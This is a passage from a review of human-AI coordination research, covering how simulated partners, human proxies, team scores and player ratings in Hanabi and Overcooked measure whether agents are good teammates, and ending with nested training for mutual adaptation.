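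Jones and colleagues then told the model to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, mixed pairs wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs. Their accuracy improved slightly (p = 0.04) but stayed far below that of human pairs (p < 0.001). Participants thought this partner was human 59% of the time, no different from guessing, but rated it below human partners for helpfulness and for adapting to them.

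On this evidence, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were not yet good partners for people in games where players have to develop their own labels. Both models are now well behind the ones that wrote the Hanabi programs, and newer models may do better. The task is also harder in one respect than Hanabi with H-group conventions, where players can read in advance what each signal means. A model can't look up which tangram a particular person will call the ice skater, so it has to learn that from the person during the game.

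## Can simulated partners stand in for people in tests?

The Hanabi programs that Chirra and colleagues tested played 1,024 games with each partner, far more than most people would agree to play. Simulated partners cost little, and other laboratories can repeat the same test exactly. Researchers use four main tests in place of human partners:

| Test | Partner | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
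|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-seed cross-play | Agents from other runs of the same method | The runs settle on compatible habits | Whether people share those habits |
| Held-out population | Varied agents that the tested agent hasn't trained with | The agent copes with this population | Whether people play like its members |
| Human proxy | A program trained on recorded human play | The agent fits the proxy's version of human habits | Rare habits, and people unlike those recorded |
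| Prediction of human moves | None, only recorded games | The agent's choices resemble people's | Whether it plays well with them |

### Agreement between AIs

Zero-shot coordination aims for agents that can work together even if separate teams build them from the same description of a method. Researchers usually test this by running one program several times with different random numbers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues checked whether this shortcut matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the card game Yokai, varying details such as the network design, and trained each version eight times. They dropped 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own copies. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The shortcut therefore seems fair for this method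 in this game, although one team wrote all the versions. The study didn't test whether the agents work well with people.

A designer can raise inter-seed cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together, without learning anything about people. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough entropy bonus, the reward for randomness in training, an idealized form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point. In three-player Hanabi, a larger bonus raised the average cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28.

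Agents that score higher with partners from other training runs don't always score higher with bots trained on human games. In the two-player tests by Chirra and colleagues, plain self-play agents averaged 15.63 with other runs and 13.60 with the bots. Adding the entropy bonus raised the average with other runs to 24.43, while the average with the bots fell to 11.64, a drop within the variation between runs. One version of Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.76 with other runs and 19.70 with the bots. Another averaged slightly more with other runs, 24.32, but only 14.92 with the bots.

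An agent that does well with simulated partners can still do poorly with people. In the Other-Play study by Hu and colleagues, the self-play agent did well with agents from other training runs but poorly with members of a board game club.

A held-out population can include agents from many methods, so it tests whether an agent copes with more than one set of habits. The result depends on who is in the population. Suppose a laboratory tests agents in the X/Y game with a population in which 70% use X, while 80% of people use Y. An agent that always plays X averages 7 points in the test but 2 with people, and one that always plays Y averages 3 in the test but 8 with people. Chirra and colleagues make the general point that a population may be varied and new to the agent without representing the partners the agent will meet.

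Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* forms random teams from the agents that people submit and looks for agents that make their teams do better. An agent can't succeed by relying on copies of itself, but if most entrants train their agents in similar ways, a habit the agents share will look like good teamwork. Softmax plans to include human players later. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) argues for testing how well agents adapt over a few games, and finds that agents trained with methods designed for zero-shot coordination struggle to adapt.

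### A Hanabi test with human proxies

A human proxy is at least based on what people did, but there are few recordings of people playing Overcooked. For each kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had 9 to 14 recordings for a human model and 3 to 5 for the proxy used in tests. Descriptions of such tests can also mislead. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports that its agent scored 151.8 in Cramped Room "with the human agent", compared with 115.8 for a plain clone, but the "human agent" was a proxy.

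Hanabi has far more recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. They made two proxies for each number of players, in two steps. First they cloned the recorded players with a network that remembers the game so far, so that it can respond to how its partner has been playing. Then they refined each clone by self-play, using a training method that minimizes

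(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(C ‖ P)

L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which training lowers to raise the score. C is the clone's policy, P is the proxy's policy, and D is the KL divergence between them. The weight λ was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other.

The refinement mainly prevented scores of zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, while the proxies did so in 0.1% or fewer. With three players, the clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, and the proxies in less than 0.4%.

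Researchers who enter the challenge can access the proxies only through a server. They register their experiment in advance and get a private key, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies, seeing only what a player would see. The key works once, so entrants can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits these particular partners. They may train on 3,079 published games, about 2% of the collection. An optional second part of the challenge measures how well the agent predicts people's moves in unpublished games.

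### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in three ways. They reasoned that a proxy that had abandoned human conventions would play badly with a clone that still followed them, so they first paired the proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. An agent refined from the same clone without the penalty averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with two proxies.

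Next, they tested the proxies on recorded games that the clones had not trained on. The two-player proxies' top choice matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. The human move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time. On average, the two-player proxies knew about as much about the cards they played as people in the recorded games did (0.43 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44), and gave hints about as often when a token was available (45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47%).

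The first two checks are fairly good evidence that the proxies kept the common conventions. The averages are weaker evidence, because two players could swap the meanings of two hints without changing either average. All three checks use the same recordings, so they can't show how well the proxies represent people who weren't recorded.

The recorded games were unusually successful. The two-player games averaged 23.09 points, and none scored zero. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used 425 games from the same website, with players of all skill levels. Those games averaged 18.52 points, and about a fifth scored below 13. Doing well with the proxies therefore shows that an agent suits competent players who know the H-group conventions, but the same agent may not suit beginners.

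Cloning may also lose conventions that people use only occasionally. Fukushima and Puphal tested this with the finesse. When people played a card without hints right after a partner's colour hint to another card, only 5.7% of the plays failed, compared with the 69.6% expected from the literal evidence. They also trained their own clone on 1,700 of the published games. It learned the common convention of playing a newly drawn card after a colour hint. But when the hint touched a different card, the clone's plays failed about 6 percentage points more often than expected from the literal evidence, while people's failed 61 points less often.

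The choice of partner is an important weakness in this result. The clone scored zero in every game with its own copy, so the researchers paired it with an Off-Belief Learning agent, which almost never intends a finesse. A person who read that agent's hints as finesses would have lost lives too. The study also didn't test the challenge's two-player proxies, which had nearly 60 times as many games to learn from. A clone of Off-Belief Learning agents kept much more of the agents' play when it had 20,000 games instead of 1,858, so the proxies may have kept the finesse.

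An agent's scores with proxies and with people can differ widely. In Hu's 2022 Hanabi study, the plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone it had trained with but 16.73 with people. The drop is partly because the agent was familiar with the clone and partly because the participants included newcomers and beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play with people the ultimate validation of their proxies, but left it to future work.

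### Resemblance and fit

The challenge scores agents on how well they play with the proxies and how well they predict human moves. The table gives the two-player results for all agents except the language model DeepSeek-R1, which didn't do the prediction task. Lower prediction loss is better.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
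| Best response to a clone | Published games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone refined by self-play | Published games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Published games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | Full collection | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |
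| *For comparison: best response to a clone* | Full collection | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |

The plain clone predicts human moves best of the seven entries but scores worst. Its loss of 0.86 means that it typically assigns the human move a probability of about 42%. Off-Belief Learning typically assigns it 26% but scores ten times as much. The refined clone predicts second best but ranks only fifth by score.

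The clone scored low partly because it learned from only a small dataset of fewer than 1,900 games. In at least half of its test games, the team scored zero. A clone trained on the full collection averaged at least 19 when paired with a copy of itself. The weaker clone was still a useful training partner, since the best response to it scored 19.41.

The last row shows most clearly that an agent can play well with the proxies without playing like a person. That agent does almost as well with the proxies as they do with each other, yet it typically gives the human move a probability of less than 1%. It has to complement people's moves, which may require moves that they wouldn't make. The loss also penalizes confidence. In the X/Y game, a clone that plays Y 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible, and averages 6.8 points. An agent that plays Y 99.9% of the time averages 8 points,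 but its loss is 1.38 because it gives almost no probability to the choice that a fifth of people make.

Resemblance and fit can also occur together, as they do in the proxies' row. An agent could use one part of its program to predict its partner's moves accurately while choosing quite different moves for itself. The losses in the table come from the agents' own choices, so they don't measure how well an agent predicts its partner's moves.

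*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) instead treats alignment as similarity of play. This Microsoft study uses Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four compete to collect power cells. From more than 100,000 human games, the researchers worked out which options players had at each moment, such as attacking or running from a healthy enemy nearby, and which they chose. They then compared people with an AI on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or going straight for a goal, and playing alone or with others.

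The AI was trained to imitate people, using 7,907 hours of human play. People playing a character called Daemon spent about 56% of their time cooperating with allies, while the AI spent about 70% of its time playing alone. People also differed in how readily they fought, but the AI nearly always fled. Sharma and colleagues conclude that such agents are not aligned with humans.

The comparison shows that copying people's button presses need not reproduce how they play as a team. An agent that wanders off alone would probably frustrate its teammates. But the study didn't measure how well teams of people and AIs performed, and the human players' scores showed no visible relation to their style of fighting or exploring. It is also unsurprising that the AI varied less than people, since the researchers compared 123 people with 116 short games played by a single trained agent. A good teammate doesn't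 have to be as varied as a whole population. The example of the two robots at the same end of the table also shows that acting alike is not always good.

### Was Overcooked testing coordination?

A test with simulated partners can also measure the wrong skill. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failures between separately trained agents in the original Overcooked happen because the agents end up in situations they never saw in training, and have little to do with conventions.

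A variant of the cat-or-dog game from the Off-Belief Learning study illustrates the difference. After seeing the pet, Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal. He can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on one beforehand. But a Bob trained by self-play sees only the bulbs for his own Alice's preferred buttons during training, and he fails when a new Alice presses a different one. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

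For the main experiment, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens. They then trained ten more with varied starting points:

1. Every agent plays with every other, and the researchers save every tenth state of these games.
2. Each agent trains with its own copy, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

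The agents never learn while playing with one another, but they practise in situations that unfamiliar partners create. Average scores were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary, own copy | Ordinary, other runs | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
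| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap. In the other three, varied starts greatly improved scores with other runs. Forkel and colleagues also narrowed the gap in Overcooked by using a larger entropy bonus, without adding new partners. Both results support the criticism, but it goes too far to call the problem mostly one of unfamiliar situations in Coordination Ring. More than half of the gap remained there, falling only from 118 to 71, perhaps because cooks still have to settle on a direction. The ten agents also shared one pool of saved states, which may have made their habits more similar.

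Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that practice in more situations would not be enough for agents to work well with new partners. Cooks see only the part of the kitchen near them, and in the six test kitchens the cook who can read the order has to convey it through ingredients, a button that deducts points or an improvised signal. Agents trained from varied starting states averaged 112 points with partners from other training runs in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, compared with 36 for agents trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged only 60 in the wide version of that kitchen and below zero in the other four. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, a method that had worked well with people in the original game, averaged no more than 46 in any of the six kitchens, though the researchers suspect that their pool of training partners was too small.

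Earlier studies that ranked methods only by how well agents played with AI partners in the original Overcooked may therefore have measured how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations. The criticism also makes it less certain that the clone in Carroll's study helped by resembling people, rather than mainly by adding variety to the training. But it doesn't overturn the results with people, because people also create unfamiliar situations, and an agent that can handle them is a better partner.

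Tests between AIs can miss this weakness. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll's group had put online, including one trained with a human model. In Cramped Room, when a person left plates on several counters, the agents might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. Yet agents from separate training runs score about as well together in that kitchen as they do with copies of themselves. OvercookedV2 doesn't show how well agents would play with people either, because all its published scores come from AIs playing with AIs.

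## Is a high team score enough?

J(A, H) counts the soups that a pair delivers, whoever cooks them. A skilled person can therefore earn a respectable score with a partner that does very little, and the score doesn't show whether she would want to cook with it again. Some researchers now also work out who did what in recorded games and ask people about their partners.

### Who made the soup?

Suppose a person scores 80 points alone in Counter Circuit, where a cook can manage without a partner, and 100 points with an agent. The agent added only 20 points, but someone who saw only the team's score might think the two had worked well together. Researchers can check for this by having people play alone as well, as Laidlaw's group did in Minecraft.

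That comparison shows how much an agent adds, but not whether the two players combine their work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore look for moments when one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning, which lists the facts that must hold before an action and the facts that the action makes true. Suppose one player takes action g and the other later takes action r. The two actions form an *interdependence* if

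add(g) ⊆ pre(r)

where add(g) is the set of facts that g makes true and pre(r) is the set of facts that r requires. For example, when a cook puts an onion on an empty counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and the other cook can now pick it up. The pair of actions is a *constructive interdependence* if it also meets two conditions:

- The object ends up in a soup that the team delivers.
- The object doesn't go round in a circle. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver never held it in that state before.

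A program counts these pairs from a game's log. It translates every state into a list of facts and every action into its requirements and effects, and it records which objects the team delivered. Then it goes through the game step by step, listing the effects of each player's actions that still hold. Whenever one player's action requires something on the other player's list, the program records an interdependence and checks the two conditions.

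An invented example shows what the count adds to the score. Three teams each deliver two soups in Counter Circuit:

| Team | What the person does | What the agent does | Score | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Puts six onions on the counter | Moves them to the pots and serves both soups | 40 | 6 |
| Working apart | Makes one soup | Makes one soup | 40 | 0 |
| Working alone | Makes both soups | Wanders about | 40 | 0 |

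All three teams have the same score. The number of handovers separates the first team from the other two, but it can't distinguish a fair division of labour from one person doing everything. Researchers who want to know how much each player contributed still have to count each player's tasks.

A real experiment produced a result similar to the first two rows. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with hidden-utility self-play and agents trained with COLE, Li and colleagues' method for addressing cooperative incompatibility, both scored 120 points when paired with copies of themselves. The COLE pair had 10.23 constructive interdependencies, while the hidden-utility pair had 1.82.

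### Four agents and 36 students

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, to play 16 one-minute rounds with trained agents. The agents were trained with COLE, hidden-utility self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP, a similar method that rewards the simulated training partners for behaving differently from each other. The students played in two kitchens. In Forced Coordination the cooks need each other for every soup, while in Counter Circuit they can choose whether to cooperate.

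The researchers also counted offers, meaning objects that a person put where the agent could pick them up, and the share of offers that the agent ignored. The averages were:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
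| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, teams of a person and a COLE agent delivered almost four soups per round, at 20 points each. Those soups needed about 11 onions, yet the teams averaged fewer than two useful handovers of any kind. Even the best team with a COLE agent, which scored 120 points, had fewer than four useful handovers. Across all the games in this kitchen, the score correlated only weakly with the number of constructive interdependencies (r = 0.19).

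In Forced Coordination the correlation was strong (r = 0.81), largely because of how the walls divide the kitchen. One cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so the first must pass three onions and a dish to the second for every soup. The averages in the table come to about four constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. The count therefore adds little information beyond the score in that kitchen, and becomes informative only where people can also work apart.

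Working apart isn't always a fault, but in the Counter Circuit kitchen, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them round, so the low counts suggest that the pairs missed a better plan. Biswas and colleagues trace this to training. Putting an onion on the counter brings no reward unless the partner already knows to pick it up, whereas a cook who carries it round will eventually get a soup. Agents that learn from the score alone therefore seldom discover passing if they can succeed without it.

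The researchers also paired the agents with a scripted cook that put onions on the counter and left the rest to its partner. Agents trained with hidden-utility self-play and Fictitious Co-Play ignored every onion and scored zero, even though one cook can make soup alone in this kitchen. COLE ignored 89% of the onions and averaged 36 points. The problem showed up in the score here because the scripted cook never changed its plan. A person whose onions pile up can start cooking alone, which raises the score without making the agent a better partner.

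The shares of ignored offers probably overstate how often agents turned people down. Any object a player puts on the counter may count as an offer, even if she only wanted to free her hands. In Forced Coordination, where the partner has no other source of ingredients, about 40% of the objects still went unused.

Biswas and colleagues then added a bonus for cooperation to the reward in training:

r = r_task + 0.3 · r_teaming

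where r_teaming measures the constructive interdependencies. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and hidden-utility self-play passed more and more objects as training went on, and scored about as much as before. The researchers present this as cooperation that doesn't reduce performance. One could also object that the extra handovers produced no extra soup. An agent that earns points for passing may pass onions that it could have carried to the pot just as quickly, and a person might find that annoying. The results come from training curves, so a test with people would have to show whether the bonus makes these agents better partners.

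### High scores with an unpopular partner

People may also dislike a partner that helps them score well. In a 2021 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues expected participants to score higher with Other-Play than with the rule-based SmartBot and to prefer it, but neither happened. Participants played three games with each agent. After each game, they rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

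In the direct comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven questions, including which agent was more reliable and which was the better player. They were split only on which one took more mental effort to play with. The three people who reached 24 points with Other-Play, one short of perfect, all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu's group suggests that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. In an account by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the group works, one participant calls SmartBot dumb but workable, while another says Other-Play's bad moves gave them a headache. The researchers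 add that strange moves damaged trust most, especially when their benefit wasn't immediately obvious.

Participants agreed more with "The team is playing well" after high-scoring games, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in their answers. Their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. Co-author Ross Allen concludes in the laboratory's account that performing well and being trusted or preferred are "two separate problems".

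The study compared one learned agent with one set of hand-written rules, so it couldn't show whether people dislike learned agents in general. Its participants were also mostly experienced players. In 2025, Siu and colleagues had 241 people each play eight games with a wider range of agents. This time, some learned agents were rated higher than rule-based ones, and agents trained with Off-Belief Learning were among the most popular.

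These agents build on the literal meaning of hints, so people may find their moves easier to follow than Other-Play's. If that is the reason, people in 2021 objected to how their partner played and didn't care whether a programmer or a training run had produced its rules.

### Can tests between AIs predict what people will like?

In the larger study, the researchers also looked for properties of an agent that could predict, before anyone played with it, how people would rate it. They compared people's ratings with how well each agent scored with other AIs, how varied its actions were, and how often it made *dominated* moves, which are worse than some alternative whatever the circumstances. Throwing away a playable card is a typical example.

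The score of the human-AI team predicted people's preferences less well than some of these measurements did. Siu and colleagues list the ability to team with other AIs among the better predictors, but they also reject the common assumption that people will prefer an agent because it scores well with other AIs. The two statements are compatible because "other AIs" can mean three kinds of partner:

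| Partner in the test | Does a higher score predict better ratings from people? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Weakly to moderately |
| An agent from another run of the same method | Weakly to moderately |
| An agent trained or written with a different method | No, once RandomBot is left out (r = 0.047) |

RandomBot picks its moves at random. It scores badly with everyone and people dislike it, so one such agent can create a correlation between scores and ratings. Suppose four agents score 10, 12, 14 and 16 with partners from other methods, and people rate them 4, 5, 5 and 4. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth agent that scores 0 and is rated 1 raises it to 0.89, but the score doesn't help in choosing among the four agents worth considering.

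Scores with a wide range of AIs predict results with people less well than scores with AIs made by the same method. This is odd, since people are also unlike the agent. Perhaps an agent that does badly even with a copy of itself makes plain mistakes that people notice too. Its scores with AIs made by other methods also depend on those AIs' habits, which people may not share.

Tests between AIs help developers rule out agents that people will certainly dislike, but are much less useful for finding the agent that people will like best.

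### A questionnaire for cooperation

Most studies use their own survey questions, which makes the answers hard to compare. Attig and colleagues tested their two questionnaires on 409 people: 94 who played Hanabi, 182 who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 who used Tesla's trip planner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." People answer on a scale from 1 to 6. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

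The Hanabi players played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with Rainbow, an agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. On average, they rated the person's cooperativity 4.1, Piers's 3.7 and Rainbow's 2.4. All the differences were significant, but the difference between the person and Piers was small (d = 0.23), while that between the two agents was very large (d = 1.22). Ratings of the team as a whole followed the same order.

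The result appears to repeat the 2021 finding, but Rainbow is a poor representative of learned agents. It trained with a single partner, and agents trained that way tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. People may have rated it low simply because it played badly. After the games but before the questionnaires, participants also learned whether their partner was a person or a machine. That knowledge may have raised the ratings of human partners and could easily account for a small difference.

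The cooperativity scale was reliable. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's α between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers removed a fifteenth statement that fitted badly with the rest. The teaming scale was less consistently reliable. In Hanabi, people's answers to the three statements about their own contribution were only weakly related (α between 0.37 and 0.50), so those answers are weak evidence on their own.

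### Letting people set the agent's behaviour

If people value a partner for reasons other than the score, a designer could let them choose how it behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, built an Overcooked agent with settings for this purpose. Their method, *Behavior Shaping*, resembles hidden-utility self-play, because it gives the agent private rewards for certain actions. The difference is that the agent can see the weights on those rewards, so that a person can set them later. In training, the agent's reward is

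r = R + Σₖ ωₖ · bₖ

R is 1 whenever either cook delivers a soup. The three bₖ stand for putting an onion in a pot, filling a dish and delivering it, and each is 1 when the agent itself takes that action and 0 otherwise. The weights ωₖ are chosen at random for each training game, so one network learns many styles. After training, a person can set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

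The cook who wants to practise difficult deliveries could use such a setting. The control for delivering covers both filling and delivering a dish. If she chooses "Discourage", a soup is worth 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 to the agent when the agent fills and delivers it, and 1 when she does. The agent has learned to leave that work to her under this setting. It doesn't have to infer her goal from her actions, as it would in an assistance game, but she can only express wishes for which the designer has provided a control.

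In a first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent, with all settings neutral and hidden. Teams with the new agent scored higher, and people preferred it, in every one of the five original kitchens except Forced Coordination. So when the agents clearly differed in performance, people preferred the one whose teams scored higher.

The second experiment used the same agent throughout and varied only what people could see and change. Each of 116 participants played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with fixed settings that they could see and three with hidden settings. They earned a bonus for every soup. After each round, they used a sliding scale, which the researchers divided into 21 steps, to rate how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was.

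The table compares partners with the same score, allowing for the kitchen and the settings. Each figure is the change in rating relative to a partner with hidden settings:

| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings on display | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Just seeing the partner's settings made it more predictable, but people enjoyed it more only if they had chosen the settings themselves. Having that control raised enjoyment slightly more than one extra soup per round did, and each extra soup raised it by 1.23 steps. People rated the partner lower when they thought it wasn't following its settings, and the drop was larger if they had chosen those settings.

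For a tenth round, participants could pick any of the three partners, and most picked the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one activity and discourage the other, although different settings had scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a predictable partner. That is plausible, but participants had tried the controls for only three rounds in the kitchen they were playing. They may not have known which settings earned the most and may have chosen a clear division of roles as a sensible first guess.

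### Does a rating measure alignment or only comfort?

A person's rating can reveal what she wanted from the game, such as practice at deliveries, which isn't in any log. Ratings also reflect real faults. In Hanabi, people gave lower ratings to agents that made dominated moves, and in Overcooked they rated an agent lower for ignoring the settings they had given it. In Attig's studies, the cooperativity scale correlated more strongly with how competent people found their partner (0.74 on average) than with how warm they found it (0.57), so it doesn't measure only friendliness.

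Ratings and performance also often agree, as they did for the Overcooked agent that Jha's group trained across many kitchens and for Laidlaw's Minecraft assistants.

The case for comfort relies on evidence that people can feel they are cooperating when the record suggests otherwise. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), the extended version of the interdependence study, includes a questionnaire that the students filled in after every round. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, they rated "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" an average of 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3 (p = 0.003). Yet according to the logs, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's offers there. The students also tended to agree that the agent had tried to work with them.

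This discrepancy is real but small. An average of 3.33 is lukewarm praise, and the test treats the 169 answers as independent even though each student gave several. Biswas and colleagues point out that some students preferred to work alone. A partner that stayed out of their way may have suited these students, and they could reasonably call it responsive even if it never touched an onion they had put down.

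The strong preference for SmartBot of the Hanabi player who scored twice as much with Other-Play is harder to explain away. The experimenters had offered an extra $50 gift card to the highest scorer, so players had a reason to care about points. If this player wanted only points, they favoured the agent that was worse for that goal, but if they also wanted a game in which both partners understood each other, their rating was accurate and the score measured only part of what they wanted.

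Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a pleasant partnership is part of the goal. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that it is, and that people and AI complement each other fully only when the work also suits the person. This seems right for a game that people play for fun, but it is less convincing for the uses Lincoln Laboratory has in mind, such as surgery and missile defence, where a patient or a ship's crew bears the consequences of a bad decision. An operator's comfort is a poor reason to accept worse results in those settings. Even so, an expert who can't stand the system may stop using it, as several Hanabi experts in effect did.

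Ratings are the natural test of acceptability because they measure it directly. Researchers also need to check the logs when they use ratings to judge behavioural compatibility, because people don't notice every missed handover. Ratings are weakest as evidence of goal alignment, because the experimenters set the goal in these games and people gave their ratings soon after playing. A better test would be to ask each person beforehand what she wants and check later whether she got it. The cook who wants to run the kitchen by herself could play a few rounds alone before and after a week with the agent. If she delivers no more soups alone afterwards than before, a high rating would show that she enjoyed the week, but not that she got what she wanted.

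## What happens when the human adapts too?

A person who plays with an agent for a week will play differently by the end, because she will have learned the kitchen, picked up some of the agent's habits and found ways around others. Most training leaves out this adaptation. A behavior-cloned partner keeps imitating the same recordings however the agent behaves, and the saved policies in a Fictitious Co-Play pool no longer learn.

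The ten-round X/Y game shows what this can cost. With people who never change, the best agent opened with Y, because 80% of people do, and then copied its partner's last choice. Suppose the person copies too. If the two match in the first round, they match in every round. If they don't, they swap choices each time and never meet, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The average scores are:

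| Agent | Person who never changes | Person who copies the agent's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with Y, then copies | 98 | 80 |
| Plays Y every round | 80 | 98 |

A designer who tested only with fixed partners would choose the agent that does worse with adaptable people.

Human adaptation can also make a poor agent look good. Suppose a pair earns 10 points per round if the agent delivers soups while the person fills the pots, 6 if they swap roles, and nothing if both do the same job. If the agent always fills the pots, a person who starts out filling them too will learn to deliver instead. The score rises from 0 to 6, which looks like growing teamwork, but only the person has adapted, and the pair is stuck at 6 points when it could earn 10. Carroll's group saw something similar when people learned to keep clear of a self-play agent that always followed the same route.

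### Training with partners that adapt

In their AAMAS paper *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train the agent with partners that respond to it. Their version of Overcooked has three salads, each worth the same. A divider separates the two cooks, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side, so they must settle on the same recipe without talking. In *NestRL*, the full version of the paper, the same pair plays five consecutive episodes of 40 steps each.

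The method builds its agents in levels:

- *Level 0* consists of hand-written cooks. Each one always makes the same salad, whatever its partner does.
- *Level 1* cooks learn by playing with level 0 cooks. They don't know in advance which salad their partner makes, so they have to watch and follow.
- *Level 2* is the agent that will meet people. It learns by playing with a pool of level 1 cooks, which no longer learn but still respond to what they see.

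The level 2 agent maximizes E[ J(A, B₁) ], where B₁ is a level 1 cook drawn at random from the pool. This objective resembles that of Fictitious Co-Play, but here the agent's early moves affect which salad its partner will choose, so training rewards the agent for making those moves clear. Biswas and colleagues describe the problem as an *interactive POMDP*, in which the hidden part of the situation includes how the partner reasons about the agent. They stop at level 2 because people rarely reason about one another much beyond that.

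Letting two agents learn together would be a simpler way to expose an agent to adaptation, but they could invent a private code. For example, one agent might happen to step left before making the tomato salad. If the other learns to respond, the first gets more reward for stepping left, and the habit becomes a signal. This requires both agents to learn. In nested training only one learns at a time, so it can use its partner's existing responses but can't teach it new ones. The cooks at the lowest level use no signals, so higher levels have no code to inherit.

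*NestRL* turns this argument into a proof, assuming that each level learns perfectly and that a single policy can do as well as possible with every partner in the pool. The proof covers only codes that fail with everyone who doesn't share them. It doesn't rule out a milder problem, in which all the level 1 cooks share some quirk from their training and the level 2 agent learns to exploit it.

The experiments support the main idea. Agents that learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 18.75% with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same salad. For agents from nested training, the drop was 5 to 28 percentage points.

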